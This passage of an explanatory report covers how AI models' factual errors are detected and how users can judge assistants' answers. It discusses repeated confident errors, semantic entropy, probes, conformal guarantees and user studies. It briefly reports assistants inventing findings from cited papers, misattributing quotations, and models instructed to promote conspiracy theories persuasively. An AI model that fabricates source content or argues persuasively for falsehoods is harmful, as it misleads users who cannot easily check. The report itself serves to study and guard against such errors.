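Comparing answers doesn't detect the error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover this case, which can arise from a common misconception in the training data or a systematic error in reasoning. Post-training can also cause it. If a model has learned to say "Canberra" every time on 70% evidence, comparing its answers will show no disagreement.

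How common such errors are depends on the model and the questions. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on a set of general-knowledge questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35 in five pairs of open models. Over ten new samples, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of these errors. Based on the paper's counts, confident errors were 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' errors, so the 68.4% applies to a fairly small group.

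Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51, barely better than guessing, on post-trained ones. The low figure may apply mainly to confident errors, because those are what they drew repeated samples for. If it held generally, it would contradict the *Nature* study, where all six models were post-trained and the AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81.

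In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the two kinds of error separately in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as that answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So as models improve, asking again can't reveal a growing share of their remaining errors.

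The table shows how well different methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. Each range covers four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, on science and trivia.

| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
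| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy fails in the last column almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for having no variation. The drop in the other rows is more informative because it suggests that the problem is not limited to the sampled text. A probe on the model's own activations still detects many self-consistent errors, but fewer of them than of other errors.

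The last row uses a second model as a check. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its activations estimates whether the answer is right. This helps because models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. Some of the benefit comes from the second model's greater knowledge. When Tan and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to check the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one, the best result came from the larger model's activations alone. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also helped, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845.

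*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) applies the same idea without activations. It pools sampled answers from several models, groups them by meaning, and computes entropy over the whole pool. An error that one model repeats then shows up as disagreement, unless the other models have learned the same misconception.

Rewording the question is another check, but it doesn't help much against widely held myths. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts and found that most errors on TruthfulQA's trick questions stayed the same. On a medical benchmark, the errors looked much more like random guesses. The paper also tested four common detection scores on TruthfulQA, including one that compares samples. All four were significantly related to whether an answer stayed the same across prompts, but none was significantly related to whether it was right, though two came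 close.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

The best current models still make many errors of the other kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November, contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

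The top five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Even if failures were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time. Weaker models fell much further. Among 12 selected models, the lowest consistent score was 18.6%, though all 12 got nearly every family right at least once.

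Most of these failures therefore do not come from a lack of ability, and asking again has a good chance of exposing them. But the benchmark favours unstable questions by design, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about text-only questions.

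### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A semantic entropy of 0.80 doesn't tell anyone how likely an answer is to be wrong. To act on it, a user needs a cutoff, and conformal prediction sets one using questions with known answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For multiple-choice questions and a 10% error target, it goes like this:

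1. Take 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each question a score that is high when the model is badly wrong, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. When a model gives four options 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the user receives the first two. A smaller set indicates that the model is more confident.

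The proof is short. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is at or below the 90th smallest of the other scores in 90 of those places, so the set contains the right answer with a probability of 90%. In general, with $n$ questions and an error target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and

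$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit assumes no ties. Nothing here requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated or even sensible. If they were random noise, the guarantee would still hold, but the sets would contain about 90% of all the options and would be useless.

The guarantee is also only an average over new questions and over possible choices of the 99 questions. For one particular choice, the true rate follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about 1,000 questions, which usually keeps the rate between 88% and 92%.

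The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of question separately. If nine in ten questions are easy and the method is always right on them, it can be wrong on every hard question and still be right 90% of the time. People who know which groups of questions matter can calibrate each group separately, but no method can guarantee the rate for every individual question without further assumptions.

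### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

A list of possible answers makes sense for a multiple-choice test but not for a biography, which could be written in endless ways. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead make the answer less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" would be true in more possible cases than a sentence naming the farm, so removing details has the same effect as adding answers to the list.

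In their system, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It writes five more answers and scores each claim by the number of these in which it appears, using its stated confidence to break ties. For each calibration question, people check every claim and record the lowest cutoff that removes all the false ones. If a biography contains two false claims, one appearing in one of the new answers and the other in three, the cutoff must be just above three. The conformal threshold is the cutoff at the usual position in the sorted list. On a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below the threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text. All the remaining claims are correct with the chosen probability.

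Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 questions of each of three kinds:

- For biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from roughly a quarter to about 80%, at the price of about half the claims.
- For questions typed into Google, it rose by about 15 percentage points, and the system deleted about a quarter of the claims.
- For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the steps also brought a gain of about 15 points.

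When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name. The filtered answer kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, with his dates. The filter also deletes correct claims that GPT-4 did not repeat. It can even delete everything, and an empty answer counts as correct.

Conformal filtering handles repeated errors better than semantic entropy does, but it removes more text to do so. A false claim that appears in all five new answers gets the top score, so any cutoff that removes it also removes almost everything else. If more than the permitted share of calibration answers contain such a claim, the threshold rises so high that the guarantee still holds but the user gets little or no text.

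With so few questions, the result also depends on which ones go into the calibration set. Across 1,000 random splits into two halves of 25 questions, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

### When new questions differ from the old ones

These guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and go to the same system. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated the filter on claims that GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto, applied it to claims from open models, and found that the filtering was not robust to this change.

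Changing a model's settings can make the method less reliable, even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature and the quantization (the numerical precision used to store a model's parameters). Across eight small models and four datasets, tests that used one setting throughout substantially overstated how reliable the method would be after a change. Customers of a commercial model should therefore expect to recalibrate whenever the provider updates it.

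Corrections exist for some kinds of change. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a correction that gives more weight to calibration questions resembling the new ones, but it requires an estimate of how the two sets differ. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the approach to language models given questions from a new subject area.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* how badly a threshold can transfer to a different set of questions. They trained a copy of Qwen3 14B to judge the original model's answers, then used 500 trivia questions to convert its judgements into probabilities. The system showed an answer only if its probability was above a threshold, and otherwise replied "I don't know". On new trivia questions, it answered 30.9% of the time, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on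 the original model's P(True), and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. They then used the system unchanged on questions from Google searches.

| Questions | Required confidence | Share answered | Wrong among those answered | Highest acceptable share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 65% | 41% | 16% | 35% |
| Trivia | 85% | 21% | 11% | 15% |
| Google searches | 65% | 15% | 46% | 35% |
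| Google searches | 85% | 4% | 34% | 15% |

On the Google questions, the system scored worse than one that never answers, under a rule that makes answering worthwhile only above the required confidence. This was partly because the grading was too strict. A partial check by hand found that the automatic grader had rejected many correct answers, and with those grades corrected, the system scored nearly as well as one that never answers. It also ranked its answers much better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, so its ranking transferred better than its probabilities.

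Terven and colleagues used ordinary calibration, which has no guarantee after such a change. They also point out that a conformal guarantee for abstention usually limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, not the share of shown answers that are wrong. With a 10% limit, a system could answer 20 questions out of 100, get 10 wrong, and still meet the guarantee, even though half of the answers shown would be false.

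### What each method costs

| Method | Extra work for each question | Access needed | Known answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, or semantic entropy from counts | about ten more answers and the comparisons between them | text only | none |
| Semantic entropy from probabilities | the same | token probabilities | none |
| Semantic entropy probe | almost none | activations | none |
| Probe on a second model | one run of that model | the second model's activations | enough to train the probe |
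| Conformal threshold | whatever the score costs | whatever the score needs | about 100, preferably 1,000 |
| Conformal removal of claims | five more long answers, splitting and counting | text only | at least 50 long answers, checked claim by claim |

Sorting ten answers by meaning takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison requires checking entailment in both directions. Generating the ten answers can also take a lot of compute if the model reasons at length.

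For conformal methods, labeling the data may take more work than the computing. Mohri and Hashimoto checked every claim themselves because they had found so many mistakes in fact-checks done by paid online workers for earlier research.

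## How a user can judge a given answer

Most people judge an assistant's answer by reading it, since they can't inspect the model's activations or test it on a thousand questions with known answers. Experiments suggest that reading alone barely helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### How well people judge answers by reading them

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. (It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, according to UC Irvine (2025).) In the first part of the study, 122 Americans each read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities or,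 for trivia, from P(True).

| Model and questions | Answers that were right | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' own confidence was a much better guide, so the models had information that readers couldn't get from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at judging the answers than other readers.

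Readers also thought the models were right on those questions far more often than they were. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this gap, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and anyone used to better performance would overestimate a model that is right half the time. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

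In the second part, another 179 people read explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People's average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

Readers did respond to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across these experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they gave a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps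 only if the reader has another way to find the right one, and most of these participants lacked the expertise to work it out themselves.

### What confidence labels and sources add

These models are now old, but the difficulty doesn't seem to come from the models alone. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran an experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person spent at least 30 seconds on a single screenshot of a chat about gardening, physics or medicine, in which the answer was either right or seriously wrong. The wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, multiplied a force by a mass to get an acceleration, or gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood-pressure drug.

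People rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and that of wrong answers at 3.63, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the screenshots also showed an indicator of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". Answers marked as high confidence were rated 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the indicator had about the same small effect as whether the answer was true. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a measurable effect on their trust.

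The experiment measured first impressions of a stranger's chat, and no decision depended on them. It can't show how someone would treat an answer about a dose they were about to take. Several of the researchers also worked at Meta, which makes its own assistant.

In interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29, Warren and colleagues found that people understood a confidence figure in incompatible ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its work, and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A user who reads "85%" this way will check less than one who expects 15 wrong answers in every 100.

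The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American users in May 2025. About 81% had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge accuracy. Only 14 people said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. People most often checked answers by searching online or looking at the sources the assistant gave, and least often by asking the assistant how confident it was or comparing several assistants. These results are self-reported, so respondents may have presented themselves too favorably.

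### Manner, and answers that change

A chatbot's friendly manner can also hide errors. In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Offering people a way to verify the information made them more sceptical.

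*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. People rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, which shows that an answer can seem informative because it is persuasive. Ordinary assistants don't have such instructions, and telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

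A single answer may also not be typical of what the assistant would say if asked again. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, with answers annotated by hand by its staff. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated rules as current, and several described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The ODI, a British data policy institute, tested 11 models on citizens' questions about government and also found them inconsistent.

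Twenty-two British questions show why it is risky to judge an assistant by one good reply, though they can't establish how often answers change in general.

### Sorting the question

A user can do better by first asking what kind of question it is, because different kinds of answer fail in different ways.

| Kind of question | Example | Typical error | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often-repeated fact | the capital of Australia | a popular myth | usually none, or a search for the myth itself |
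| One-off detail | the founding year of a small museum | a plausible guess | repeat the question, then ask someone with the records |
| Recent event or current rule | this year's tax allowance | outdated or unconfirmed information | an official page with a date |
| Calculation | the acceleration of a block | a wrong step or formula | redo it with a calculator or code |
| Causal claim | a supplement prevents colds | a correlation reported as an effect | the study and its design |

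Models rarely get often-repeated facts wrong unless most of the training text is wrong, but they tend to make up the kind of detail that appears there only once.

Recent events are difficult even for an assistant that can search the web, because false claims may spread online before anyone has checked them. In an analysis from August, Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online. In some cases the charity had already published articles about them, so an assistant won't necessarily use a correction even when one exists.

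Calculations are the easiest to check because a user can redo them without trusting anyone, however confident the answer sounds. The wrong physics answer in the experiment by Warren and colleagues multiplied 4 newtons by 2 kilograms to get an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared. A newton is the force that accelerates one kilogram by one metre per second squared, so 4 newtons accelerates 2 kilograms by 2 metres per second squared. Doubling the mass should also halve the acceleration, but the wrong formula doubles it.

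Many questions are of more than one kind. For example, the right dose of a common drug is an often-repeated fact, but it may also depend on a recent guideline change and a calculation from the patient's weight. When it does, the user needs to check each part separately.

### How sure the user needs to be

A model in a test that penalises errors can only answer or abstain, but a user can also look the answer up. Suppose that a check costs $k$ and always gives the right answer, and that acting on a wrong answer costs $C$ more than acting on the right one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting without a check costs $(1-p)C$ on average. Skipping the check is therefore worthwhile when

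$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{C}$$

If an error would be ten times as bad as the trouble of checking, the user needs to be 90% certain of the answer to skip the check. The threshold rises to 95% if the error would be twenty times as bad, and to 99.9% if it would be a thousand times as bad. Nothing a user can get from the assistant alone will justify 99.9% certainty, so for a drug dose or a legal deadline the user may as well go straight to a pharmacist or the court's own rules. A film recommendation needs no check, because watching a bad film is about as bad as the trouble of reading reviews.

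In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered it important to know when an assistant lacks confidence about health, compared with 42% for games and role-play. But only 39% named high stakes as a reason for double-checking.

It is safer to set the threshold for checking an answer before reading it. A long, fluent explanation raises users' confidence without improving their judgement, and a user who has already decided to check before signing a contract is less likely to skip the check because the explanation sounds convincing.

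### Asking for a probability

The user can then ask the assistant for a few possible answers, with a probability for each. This takes little effort, and the list may include a serious alternative that a single answer would leave out.

A model's stated confidence is more useful for ranking answers than as a literal probability, because models favour a few round values and tend to be overconfident. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results for many kinds of confidence signal and finds AUROCs of about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. That is clearly better than the 0.6 that readers achieved by judging explanations, although the comparison is loose because the questions and models differ.

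An AUROC in that range still leaves many errors among the confident answers. In an example from the same paper, a model is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would also discard more than half of its right ones.

A low confidence number from an assistant is a good reason to check its answer. A high number is less informative, because some models give one for almost everything. To test for this, a user can ask the assistant ten questions from their own field, including a few it probably can't answer. Ten questions are far too few to measure calibration, but they are enough to notice if it gives a number like 95% every time.

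### Repeating the question without hints

A user can also ask the question again in several new chats and compare the answers. Each chat has to be new because everything earlier in a conversation, including the first answer, is part of the model's input. Many assistants can carry information from one chat to another, so the user needs to switch that feature off or use a temporary chat.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. "When did the museum open?" is neutral, but "The museum opened in 1962, didn't it?" encourages the model to agree even if the date is wrong. "Are you sure?" can also act as a hint, since people tend to ask it when they think an answer is wrong.

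A mistake in a question can be a less obvious hint. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The allowance, a limit on tax-free savings in Britain, was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. A user can avoid this by checking the facts in a separate question, such as what the allowance is, before asking for advice.

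Agreement between chats is weaker evidence when the assistant searches the web. Five matching answers may all come from the same page, in which case they are little better evidence than one. Disagreement about a recent event is also harder to interpret, because the facts may have changed between chats. The user can compare the dates of the sources to check for this.

### Checking outside the model

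Asking the same model again can't reveal an error that it makes every time. To find such an error, the user needs evidence from outside the model, and can start by checking the source it cites.

Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt more confident when an assistant's answers came with sources. Those who checked the sources got better at recognising when to rely on the assistant, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. In other experiments, people often didn't click on the links.

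It's worth clicking on citations because they can be wrong in several ways. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links to websites that didn't exist. It's harder to notice when the source is real but doesn't contain the claim. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a 2018 paper on using poetry to talk about environmental change. Claude replied that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*). The paper studied poems written in community workshops. It didn't measure memory, and the number 27% isn't in it. Being the paper's author was the only reason Illingworth noticed the error.

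The best-known measurements concern news. The BBC examined several assistants' answers to questions about current stories. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) reports that 51% of the answers had problems, a fifth contained clear factual errors, and more than 10% included quotations wrongly attributed to BBC articles. In a later, larger study organised by the European Broadcasting Union, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The study concluded that assistants routinely misrepresent news, whatever the language, country or platform.

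Both studies are more than a year old, and assistants have improved a lot since, so the BBC's percentages probably no longer apply. Broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because assistants compete with them for readers. But in 2026, Full Fact still found that models varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

Checking a citation usually takes a couple of minutes. The user opens the page and searches it for the number, name or phrase that matters. If it is there, the user should check that the page is current and covers the right place, because a correct rule for Scotland may be wrong for England. If the page took the figure from another source, as a news article about a study does, the user should find the original. Websites that copied the same press release count as one source.

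Asking the same assistant whether its source supports the claim is not an outside check, because the assistant may repeat an earlier misreading of the page. The assistant can still save time by quoting the relevant sentence, which the user can search for on the page.

### Checking a causal claim

A real source that contains the exact words may still not be enough to support a causal claim. Suppose an assistant says that a supplement prevents colds and cites an article reporting that people who take it have fewer colds. The citation is accurate, but people who buy supplements may also sleep more, smoke less or have fewer small children at home, and any of these could explain the difference. People who are often ill might also have stopped taking the supplement because it didn't seem to work, which would make the remaining users look healthier.

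The user should therefore ask what study supports the claim and what else could explain the result. If the researchers decided at random who got the supplement, other habits should be about equally common in both groups, and a large difference in colds is good evidence of an effect. If people decided for themselves, the user should check whether and how the researchers accounted for differences between the groups. In the drug records described earlier, comparing patients whose illness was equally severe reversed the conclusion.

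Steyvers and colleagues chose the length of each explanation themselves and balanced the lengths across questions, so their result supports the claim that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. If they had only observed that people trust long answers more, the reason might have been that models write more about subjects where they are more accurate.

An assistant can help with both questions by listing alternative explanations the user hadn't thought of and by finding trials. But asking it the causal question again is a weak check. If people writing about a subject often mistake a correlation for an effect, the model may make the same mistake in every chat.

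### A worked case

The following numbers are all invented. Someone asks an assistant when a small local museum was founded. On questions of this kind, the assistant is right 80% of the time. The user asks again in four new chats. All the answers agree for 90% of the questions where the first answer is right, and for 30% of those where it is wrong. Out of 1,000 such questions:

| | Answers agree | Answers disagree | Total |
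|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| First answer wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Share right | 92% | 36% | 80% |

If the answers agree, the probability that the first one is right rises from 80% to 92%:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.72}{0.78} \approx 0.92$$

If they disagree, it falls to 0.08/0.22, or 36%. The first answer is then probably wrong, though it could still be the likeliest of several.

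Whether the user should call the museum to check the date depends on what the date is for. The call would take time worth £5. If the date is for a leaflet that would cost £50 to reprint, an error costs ten times as much as the call, so the call is worthwhile unless the user is at least 90% sure of the date. If it is for an engraved sign that would cost £100 to replace, the threshold is 95%.

| | Leaflet (threshold 90%) | Sign (threshold 95%) |
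|---|---|---|
| Before repeating (80%) | call | call |
| Answers agree (92%) | print | call |
| Answers disagree (36%) | call | call |

A check is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. Repeating the question saves a call in 78% of cases for the leaflet, but the person ordering the sign has to call the museum whatever the result, so they should skip the repeats.

If another four chats also agree, the answer's chance of being right will probably stay close to 92%, still short of 95%. The 60 wrong answers that survived the first batch are the ones the model tends to repeat, so most of them will probably survive the second batch too. If the second batch were as informative as the first, agreement would raise the chance to 97%.

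A model from another company is a better choice, because it is less likely to make the same errors. If it gives the same date for 85% of the 720 right answers and 20% of the 60 wrong ones, the two models agree on 612 right answers and 12 wrong ones. That is 98% right, which is enough even for the sign. But the figure will be lower if both models rely on the same faulty web page, because they will share many more errors.

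The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions:

| Right before repeating | Wrong answers that agree | Right if answers agree | Right if answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 80% | 10% | 97% | 31% |
| 80% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 30% | 98% | 73% |

The row in which 80% of wrong answers agree resembles a question about a popular myth, where repeating the question gives the user almost no information. If the user starts out 80% confident in an answer, agreement can raise that confidence to the 95% threshold only if fewer than about 19% of wrong answers agree.

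### Where the procedure fails

Users don't know these percentages. Published benchmarks give a starting point, but a test of obscure facts will make a model look worse than it is on everyday questions, and each new version of a model may behave differently. Someone who often asks the same kind of question can record which answers turned out to be right and whether the repeated answers agreed. Everyone else can only estimate, and for them 92% means that an answer is probably right but not certain enough to risk much on.

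The user also has to sort the question correctly, which requires some knowledge of the subject. A user who doesn't know that a rule differs between England and Scotland won't think to check for the difference. Every sentence in the answer may be true of England, match its source and come back the same in every chat, yet never mention Scotland. The procedure tests what an answer contains, so it can easily miss what the answer leaves out. Asking "When would this not apply?" in a new chat may help, though the assistant may leave out the exception again.

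Some errors get past every check. If a false claim is common enough, it will appear in the assistant's answers, in those of another company's model and on the first few websites the user opens. The user can then catch the error only by going to the original record or study, but for many claims neither exists, or the user can't understand it.

Long answers are hard to verify because each claim needs its own check. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Few people will check all ten, so it makes more sense to check the one or two on which the user's decision depends and accept that the rest may contain an error.

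A user may not have time to check even a single claim. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted that they probably wouldn't check a source when in a rush. Skipping the check is often reasonable, provided that a wrong answer would do as little harm as the user thinks.
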